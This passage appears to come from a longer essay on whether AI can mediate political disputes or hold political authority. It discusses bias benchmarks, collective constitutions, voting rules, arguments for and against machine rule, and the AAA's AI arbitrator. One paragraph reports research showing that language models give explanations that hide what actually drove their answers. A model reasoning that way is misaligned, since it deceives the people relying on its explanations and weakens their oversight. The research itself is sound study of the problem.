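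In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, rather than answer political questions, in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how positive the writer seemed about the person. The ratings varied with the language and with the region where the developer was based. American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists, while Chinese models writing in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

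A model's attitude to a politician may not affect its advice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) test advice more directly in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. They had specialists write 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then changed the countries to produce 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the old border or occupy the disputed area to strengthen its position in negotiations.

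Seven models from 2024 gave noticeably different advice. Given a choice between using force and not using it, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the least inclined to recommend force. When the researchers added threatening force as a middle option, Gemini tended to recommend that instead. Llama 3.1 8B recommended force 26 percentage points more often than a larger version of the same model, so a ministry that switched to a smaller model to save money could get more warlike advice.

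The differences between models were statistically significant only for escalation. Different countries appeared in partly different scenarios, although a second analysis using only shared scenarios gave largely the same results. The benchmark also has no set of correct answers. Countries with different armies and allies arguably should get different advice, so detecting a national pattern doesn't prove the pattern is wrong. All seven models are now old, and advising one government is a different job from mediating between two.

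In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a task closer to judging a dispute. They described a possible war crime or other violation in a future year, using invented place names, then swapped the names of the two countries. Seven openly available models classified the act under the law, rated its severity, and wrote a defence of each side. Another model compared the two sets of answers and scored the differences from 0 to 15.

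Two long answers always differ a little, so the researchers also tested fictional countries and pairs such as France and Germany for comparison. All seven models treated the two countries less evenly when they were in conflict or political tension. The increase in unevenness ranged from 0.5 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 2.1 for Qwen3.5-122B. China–Taiwan had the highest average score, 5.3, just above Russia–Ukraine, while Ethiopia–Eritrea scored 2.9. Hiding the countries' names from the judge made little difference, which suggests that the judge's own views did not produce the result.

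Some of the unevenness arose because models rejected a scenario's premise. Qwen3.5-122B did this for one country but not the other in 22% of the pairs involving conflict or tension. In a mediation, that would mean taking one side's allegation seriously and telling the other that the event could not have happened. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score, 2.9, but partly because it often refused to answer in both cases, which treats the parties equally but helps neither.

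### Neutral by what standard

Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. Defining a neutral text as one halfway between the parties requires deciding which parties to count. In a hypothetical country, the three main parties stand at 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale of opinion about immigration. A new party then forms at 10, and in the next election the four parties win 40%, 30%, 25% and 5% of the vote.

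| Method | Middle position |
|---|---|
| Average of the three older parties | 5 |
| Average of all four parties | 6.25 |
| Average weighted by votes | 4.8 |

A compromise at 5.5 would be to the left of the middle if the four parties counted equally, and to the right of it if they were weighted by votes. Counting parties equally would also let five per cent of the voters pull the "neutral" position further right by founding another party at 10. Weighting by votes prevents this, but leaves out people who can't vote, such as many of the immigrants the policy concerns.

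Anthropic's test requires a model to treat matched requests alike, which avoids the need for a midpoint. The test measures only whether the model argues equally well for both sides, not whether both have an equally good case. That is reasonable for a writing assistant, but it becomes a problem for a mediator as soon as the parties disagree about facts.

Suppose a village accuses a factory of polluting its river. The owner says the factory has never released waste, but inspection records show that it has. Both sides might sign a draft stating that "the parties disagree about past releases", but that wording would treat a false claim as a respectable opinion. The owner might refuse to sign a draft that included the inspection findings. Leaving the facts out is also a choice, as it was in the Srebrenica summary that Kryshtal describes.

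Anthropic's guidelines ask Claude to be accurate, and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Someone still has to decide when a consensus exists and whose agreement it requires. Courts and scientific bodies are sensible authorities, but a government that rejects a court's jurisdiction will not regard its ruling as neutral. Governments can also define neutrality to suit themselves. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), a US executive order requires AI companies that do business with the government to supply chatbots free of political bias, but defines bias partly by the government's position on contentious issues.

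Buyl and colleagues doubt that ideological neutrality is a coherent goal, and cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wanted rival views to compete openly. Their doubt is reasonable for politics as a whole, but the parties to a particular dispute can agree on a standard for it. In a dispute over a river, for example, they can agree to accept a named laboratory's measurements.

### Donated food and the Borda count

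The people affected by a system could also supply its values. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations that serve people in need. Delivering to the nearest organisation saves the volunteers time, but one further away may serve poorer people. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues had donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff design the rule for choosing which organisation gets each donation.

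Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients described by facts such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. A program used these choices to model that person's priorities. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand, and then picked whichever of the two represented them better. When a donation arrived, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings.

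Each ranking gives an option one point for every option below it. Here is an invented case with one model from each group, in which the school is nearby and the food pantry is a long drive away in a poor district:

| Model | First (2 points) | Second (1) | Third (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | School | Shelter | Pantry |
| Volunteer | School | Shelter | Pantry |
| Recipient organisation | Pantry | School | Shelter |
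| Staff | Pantry | School | Shelter |

If the groups count equally, the school wins with 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 points, ahead of the pantry with 4 and the shelter with 2. But the participants in Pittsburgh on average gave the staff 46% of the weight, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. With those weights, the school gets 2 × 11 + 2 × 19 + 24 + 46 = 130 points and the pantry gets 2 × 24 + 2 × 46 = 140, so the food goes to the pantry.

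The Borda count has a weakness because it does not meet one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. If the shelter closes for the day, the school and the pantry tie in the unweighted count, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. Lee and colleagues chose the method partly because it tolerates errors in the individual models. A program that has learned someone's priorities from a few dozen choices will get some close comparisons wrong, and a count that uses whole rankings tends to average these errors out.

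When the researchers applied the combined rule to past donations, it sent more food than the staff had to poorer areas with worse access to food, without making the trips much longer. Participants thought that the process was fair and that their models represented them. The exercise also showed that staff had been making decisions inconsistently. The results are encouraging, but they come from a small group who broadly shared the charity's purpose. Two hostile communities dividing a water supply might not agree on the weights that the count requires.

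### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, used public input to shape a language model's written principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. During training, a model uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better, and these judgments replace many that human raters would otherwise make.

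The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed hateful, irrelevant or repeated statements. Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion.

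To find statements that both groups supported, the organisers scored each statement by roughly multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. Suppose 98% of one group and 64% of the other agree with statement A, and 80% of each agree with statement B. A has the higher average, 81%, but B has the higher score, because 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and 0.98 × 0.64 is about 0.63. The organisers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for comparing two answers.

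About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The selection method left out statements that divided the groups, such as those on whether AI should prioritize individual liberty or collective welfare. This makes sense for a general chatbot, but a mediator needs guidance most where people disagree, which is where a constitution chosen for broad agreement offers the least.

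*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test of nine kinds of social stereotype, with the clearest gains on disability and physical appearance. On OpinionQA, the two models had similar political profiles. The new principles therefore changed some behaviour but did little to change a political slant that may have come from the training text or earlier tuning.

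Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the project to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The participants could not require the company to adopt the other principles.

### Who should choose

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse. He opposes searching for the true moral theory and building it into machines, because reasonable people would still reject it and would then have to live under values they didn't accept. Fair principles might come from values that many traditions already share (such as human rights), from asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, or from voting.

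Shared principles can rule out many outcomes, such as a settlement that expels a population, but they become less useful as the question gets more specific. Priya and Frank could both endorse a right to health care and still disagree about who should get the liver.

Conitzer and colleagues start from such disagreements in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). They want developers to decide openly who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it, drawing on what voting theorists know about each method's faults. Developers already combine preferences whenever they train one reward model on many people's choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this standard method in effect ranks answers by a Borda count.

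Most developers never chose that rule. It has the weakness that appeared when the shelter closed, since how two answers rank can depend on which other answers the raters happen to see. A developer who studied the voting rule could correct this, or at least explain why they prefer the Borda count to the alternatives. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect method, but some faults are worse than others for a given use.

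Another proposal is to use several models with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes models that users can steer towards a chosen perspective, and others whose answers reflect the range of views in a population. In a negotiation, each side could prepare with a model it trusted. But the two models would still have to produce one treaty, and a transplant service whose models disagree must still choose which patient gets a liver. Values then enter through the procedure used to reconcile the models.

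Critics of participation object that a sponsor can ask people for their values and still keep control. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn that companies may use consultations to make a system look legitimate without giving participants any power over it. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI were asked what rules a chatbot should follow, but not who should own it or whether to build it. Koster and colleagues trained their system on votes, but still chose the game and the voters themselves. Even when anyone can take part, groups with more time and better organisation tend to dominate public consultations.

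The sponsor does hold the power, but it could give some of it up. An independent body could select the participants by lot, and the participants could add their own questions or reject the ones offered. The sponsor could also promise to adopt whatever passed an agreed threshold, or to publish its reasons for refusing. It would have to promise this before the vote, when it didn't yet know which principles would go against its interests.

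## Whether a fair machine should have political authority

Even if a sponsor let the public choose a system's values, someone would still have to decide how much power the system should have. Suppose the software worked from accurate data, its values came from a process that everyone thought fair, and its policies succeeded more often than those of any human government. People could still choose to use it only as an adviser. Giving it authority would require everyone to obey it, including those who think it is wrong.

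### The case for machine rule

Henrik Skaug Sætra criticised the Habermas Machine for taking human contact out of deliberation, but he has also made a detailed case for letting machines govern. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues from three premises:

1. People should judge policies by their society's basic moral values, and working out those values is the first purpose of politics.
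2. Society should carry out the policies that are best by that standard.
3. AI is better than humans at finding and carrying out the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic affairs.

If all three are true, AI should make policy in those areas. Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 could do this. He asks readers to imagine a "magical decision box" of unknown origin that takes goals and constraints and returns policies. The box has far outperformed human experts in rigorous tests and made no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons.

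Much of the case for giving a machine political authority rests on the flaws of government by politicians. Politicians have their own interests, limited time and good reasons not to plan beyond the next election. Voters already leave most policy to officials and specialists whose work they rarely see. A machine could weigh more evidence and revise a policy as soon as conditions changed, for example by adjusting restrictions daily during a pandemic.

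Citizens would still decide what kind of society they want, which Sætra considers the most important decision. He expects more of them to take part, because a debate about basic values is easier to join than one about tax law. He would require a human council to supervise the system, people who can step in when it fails, and a way to scale it back. According to a University of Oslo summary, he concludes that anyone who thinks human involvement in politics matters may need new and stronger arguments for it.

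The case depends on separating goals from means, which is hard. One of Sætra's examples is a system that sets speed limits to keep traffic moving while reducing casualties. Suppose one set of limits would prevent ten deaths a year and add 2 million hours of travel, and a stricter set would prevent fifteen deaths and add 4 million hours. The stricter limits would add 400,000 hours of travel for each additional death they prevent. If citizens say only that they value both safety and speed, the machine has to decide whether to accept that tradeoff.

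Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political, and he proposes letting citizens help design the rules, as donors, volunteers and staff did for the food charity in Pittsburgh. But as citizens settle more of these trade-offs, the machine decides less. If they settled all of them, the machine would only calculate the consequences of their choices, which might be a good way to run a country but would not be machine rule.

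### Expertise without authority

The second premise moves from what the best policy is to what society should carry out, without saying who has the right to impose it. The philosopher David Estlund calls this step the expert/boss fallacy in *Democratic Authority* (2008). The legal philosopher John Danaher sets out the reasoning that Estlund opposes in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016): some outcomes are better than others regardless of how people choose them, some people are better at recognising those outcomes, and so decisions are more legitimate when those people have the power.

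Estlund does not need to deny that experts exist. His objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody may force others to obey without a justification that all reasonable people could accept.
2. Reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are, and can suspect even a real expert of bias.
3. Knowing best therefore does not by itself give anyone the right to rule.

In the village with the reservoir, correctly calculating the best way to share the water would not entitle an engineer to lock the other households' taps.

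Defenders of machine rule can find their best answer in another philosopher, Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgment. Passengers on a sinking ship should obey an officer who knows where the lifeboats are, whether or not they voted for her. The decision box could have authority on the same grounds, because it helps citizens achieve goals they chose themselves. Citizens also have less reason to suspect bias in a ruler that has no relatives or social class and whose record anyone can check. But Sætra concedes that putting AI in power also gives power to the companies that make it, most of which want to maximise profit.

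Raz's account does not apply where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well, as in choosing whom to marry. People disagree about how many political decisions are like this.

Judging a machine by its record also requires agreement about what counts as success. Everyone can agree on how many people died on the roads last year, but critics and defenders of the British liver score could agree on every survival figure and still disagree about whether the scheme had treated young patients properly. No record could show that a machine answers that question well unless people first agreed on the right answers.

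### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

Danaher raises a different objection to machine rule. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government organised around computer algorithms, which limit how people can act within it. He thinks that legitimacy depends on both good results and a fair procedure, and argues:

1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
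2. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.
3. This reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any shelf with space. The workers know that this saves room, but they cannot find anything without the software's directions. Citizens could be in a similar position with a program that selects people for tax audits. They would know its purpose, but not which facts had made it pick them. He thinks citizens need enough detail to examine and challenge those facts.

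Designers could try to make systems easier to understand, but he sees three obstacles. Companies and governments keep their methods secret, machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote, and programs interact in ways that no single person can follow. Language models can now write a plausible explanation for any decision, but Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that these explanations can leave out what changed the answer. In one test, the correct option was (A) in every example the model was given. This made the model more likely to choose (A) in new questions, but its explanations did not mention the pattern.

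Human review is the usual remedy, but Danaher doubts that it is enough. The reviewers may not understand the system any better than citizens do. If a few specialists do understand it, everyone else has to trust them, which brings back the rule by experts that Estlund opposes. Danaher also considers giving each citizen an AI assistant, and compares this to chess teams of a person and a computer. Strong players could handicap such teams by overruling the computer too readily. Citizens might likewise get the best results by deferring to their assistants, but they would understand no more than before.

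He worries that people will accept one useful algorithmic system after another until they can no longer follow how they are governed. But he does not conclude that governments should stop using algorithms. Algorithms can catch tax evaders whom officials would miss, and a carefully built system might be less prejudiced than the officials it replaces.

Sætra replies that politicians already act on advice they cannot understand, and that people can judge a system by its results. Against this kind of reply, Danaher argues that an existing fault does not justify a bigger one. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, proposes a more precise test, under which opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. An opaque program could then time the traffic lights without wronging anybody. But a company that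 lost a public contract because of a false tax record would have a complaint if the system's opacity kept it from finding and correcting the error.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation similarly gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An institution therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign what the software recommends. The players who preferred a simple, fully explained rule for their shared pool to a more profitable neural network may have wanted similar protection.

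### The value of taking part

Some people would object to the decision box even if they understood it perfectly, because they would have no part in its decisions. One version of this objection comes from Aristotle, who thought that people need political activity to live a full human life. Sætra answers that few people are politically active now, that Aristotle also praised the philosopher's withdrawn life, and that many would gladly exchange politics for wealth and leisure. Another version is that taking part educates people, to which Sætra replies that they could learn as much by helping to design the system.

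These replies work against claims about the benefits of participation, because people may be able to get the benefits elsewhere. They work less well against an argument from equality, which the philosopher Niko Kolodny has defended in a more developed form:

1. Citizens are one another's equals.
2. Someone who makes binding decisions for people with no say in them treats them as inferiors, even if the decisions are good.
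3. Political authority therefore requires an equal say for everyone, and good results cannot replace it.

A defender of the machine can accept all of this and reply that obeying it makes nobody another citizen's inferior, because a machine is not a person. Sætra says everyone would be equally free to debate society's values and equally excluded from making policy. He adds that if the machine really had no human maker, no particular group would have a reason to object to its rule.

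Real systems have makers, as well as owners and administrators who can change the system's objective or switch it off. These people would have more power than their fellow citizens. An elected council could hold that power instead, but then the council would have the authority and use the machine as a tool.

Software that predicts votes is a harder case for supporters of participation. Suppose a town's software predicts exactly how each resident would vote and carries out the majority's choice without a vote. The policies would be the same as before, and everyone would count equally. But no resident would hear a neighbour's argument and reconsider, unless the software simulated that too, and nobody would have made a decision they could later be asked to defend. Many residents might consider this a fair exchange for keeping their evenings free. Few users of Habermolt, the website where AI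 agents deliberate for people, ever revised what their agents had said.

### Keeping conflict within politics

All these arguments treat disagreement as a problem for a good procedure to solve. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks some of it should remain. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) and *On the Political* (2005), she argues roughly that:

1. Some conflicts are between values or ways of life that no reasoning can fully reconcile, so every settlement excludes somebody.
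2. If a government presents its settlement as neutral or purely technical, the people it excludes have no recognised way to oppose it.
3. They may then turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies to destroy.
4. Politics should therefore give conflict a place where people can fight as adversaries, who accept each other's right to exist and to try to win.

A machine's reputation for fairness could make the second step more likely. In his post on BLOG@CACM, Sætra warns that people may stop questioning AI statements if they think they are neutral. The criticism that the Habermas Machine optimises for consensus would be more serious for a system that could also impose its conclusions.

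One objection is that conflict harms people. People in Yemen or Libya might welcome a little less political struggle, and patients waiting for a liver don't benefit from endless argument about who should get one. Mouffe can agree with much of this, because she rejects violence and wants opponents to share rules and institutions. Her claim about extremism is harder to assess. She pointed to the rise of the far right in Austria after years of cooperation between the main parties, but immigration and economic change could also explain that rise.

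Her argument is most convincing about what happens to the losers. A party that loses an election keeps its seats and its right to criticise the winners, and it knows when it can try again. Under machine rule, it could campaign to change the system's goals. For this to be equivalent, the goals would have to be reconsidered regularly, and the losers would need enough information to show how the current goals had harmed them. A government could arrange both, but it would also have to avoid treating each challenge as a mistake, which might be difficult if everyone believed the machine was always right.

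### An AI system for arbitration

People accept binding decisions from strangers they never elected. A builder and a client who disagree about a bill can take the dispute to a private arbitrator, and courts will usually enforce the arbitrator's decision. The American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, and its international division announced on 3 November 2025 that their "AI arbitrator" was available for construction disputes with two parties and no live testimony (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

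According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), the model was trained on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards, and its rules took effect in February 2026. A case proceeds as follows:

1. Both parties agree to use the system. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. They take turns to submit arguments and evidence in writing, with ten business days for each submission. There is no hearing.
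3. The AI summarises the claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries.
4. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's list, and either party can object.
5. The AI analyses the main issues, and the arbitrator comments on the analysis.
6. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed and issues it.

The American Arbitration Association's page *AI Arbitrator* promises "100% Human Judgment", but the parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft award, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* noted that the association had not yet published firm guidance on how closely arbitrators must review the draft. Omer Er, a lawyer quoted in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), says the arbitrator's task changes from deciding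 a case afresh to assessing the machine's reasoning. He also warns that a model trained on past awards may repeat old biases and overlook new legal arguments.

The system had not issued any awards by March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. This is probably partly because both sides must agree to use it, and a party that expects to lose has little interest in a faster decision. By December 2026, the American Arbitration Association had extended the system to commercial disputes. It advertised cost savings of 35% to 45% and decisions 20% to 25% sooner, without saying how many cases these figures came from. In May, National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) had attributed the same figures to early testing.

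The association has also announced a "Resolution Simulator", which gives parties a non-binding forecast before they file a case. The simulator is closer to mediation, because parties can ignore the forecast or use it to negotiate.

### How the law treats AI decisions

A human signature on the award reassures the parties and also serves a legal purpose. In France, only a natural person can act as arbitrator in a domestic case. The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The same classification covers similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court when the result has legal effects for the parties. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but people must make the final decision.

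In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a comparable position on software that scores defendants. It allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing, even though the software's maker kept the exact method secret, as long as the score did not determine the sentence.

Nobody yet knows how courts will treat awards that an AI has drafted. Er expects losing parties to argue that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision. In 2025 John LaPaglia made a similar complaint when he asked a federal court in California to cancel an award in favour of the games company Valve, alleging that the arbitrator had used AI to write it. A ruling on that complaint would not settle what happens when both sides have chosen the system, because the arbitrator allegedly used AI without the parties' agreement.

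Arbitration institutions are not asking for machines to have their own authority. Bolado (2026) reports in *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority* that the International Chamber of Commerce is preparing a framework that leaves decisions to arbitrators. Didia (2026), chief technology officer of the American Arbitration Association, wrote in *Practical Exposure to AI*, a set of slides for a UNCITRAL event, that "the goal is not to automate justice" but to preserve trust, legitimacy and the parties' consent.

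### Why a political dispute is different

Four things make an arbitrator's decision acceptable to people who lose, and political disputes often lack them:

| Condition | Construction dispute | Political dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Prior agreement | The parties agreed to arbitrate | Leaders may agree, but many people affected have not |
| Settled law | A contract and existing law set the standard | The parties often disagree about what the law should be |
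| Enforcement | A court can order payment and seize assets | There may be no institution stronger than the parties |
| Review | A court can cancel an award for fraud, bias or excess of power | Voters can reverse an ordinary policy, but a binding award might stop them |

Agreeing on a procedure before a dispute arises shows that both sides consented, and it also gives them a reason to choose a fair one. Companies often sign an arbitration clause when neither knows which of them will want to sue. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, expects some contracts to set limits in advance on AI-assisted arbitration, such as a maximum sum. In a political dispute, however, the parties usually know which side they are on before anyone proposes a procedure, and will judge it by the result they expect.

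The law deliberately limits how far courts can review commercial arbitration awards. American courts will not normally cancel an award because the arbitrator made a mistake, and under the 1958 New York Convention courts can refuse to enforce foreign awards only on limited grounds. Businesses can accept some risk of error in exchange for a quick and final decision because their losses are limited and they can insure against them or write a different clause next time, but a people that loses its land or its right to vote has no such protection.

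Political disputes can still go to arbitration when they resemble legal ones. After the Camp David accords, Egypt and Israel disagreed about Taba, a small area on the Red Sea coast. In 1986 they agreed to let a tribunal decide where the old boundary markers had stood. It ruled mainly for Egypt in 1988, and Israel handed over the area the next year. The question was factual, and the two countries' peace treaty already set out how to handle such disagreements.

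In 2008 Sudan's government and the southern movement that had fought it also agreed to arbitrate the borders of the Abyei region. Both sides said they accepted the tribunal's 2009 award. But they could not agree on who was entitled to vote in a referendum on the region's future, and Sudanese troops seized Abyei in 2011. A more accurate tribunal, human or machine, would not have prevented this, because the award could not settle who belonged to the region or keep the army out.

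### Whether people would accept rule by AI

One objection Sætra considers is that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they take no part in it. Researchers can test this prediction about public opinion, but a ruler may be popular without having any right to rule.

In a 2019 survey by IE University in Spain, a quarter of Europeans supported letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that would have access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% in Britain and 60% in the United States were opposed.

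The two questions were different, so the results do not show that support doubled. The 2021 question also combined two proposals, so someone who disliked politicians could have said yes mainly to have fewer of them.

*Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an experiment in which 572 people judged decisions made by EU politicians, by an AI system, or by the two together. Participants considered the politicians' process the most democratic. They rated the combined process about as highly as the politicians' on how it worked and what it produced, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. The results support Sætra's critics on machine rule, and suggest that people object much less to AI that assists elected leaders.

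More recent evidence also shows that support depends on the task. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults what role AI should play in various activities. Most accepted at least a small role for it in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits, but most wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith. Helping to find fraud involves much less authority than deciding who should receive benefits.

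People's objections to an AI judge may also depend on the procedure. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had Americans read about legal cases and rate how fair the process was. Participants rated human judges as fairer than AI ones. The gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing or gave reasons that people could understand, and in some comparisons it disappeared. The AAA's system offers no hearing, although a human arbitrator makes the final decision.

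Most of these studies took place before chatbots were widely available, so opinions may have changed. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. Experience may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to start using it. These professionals also use AI as a tool in their own work, which is different from having to obey it.
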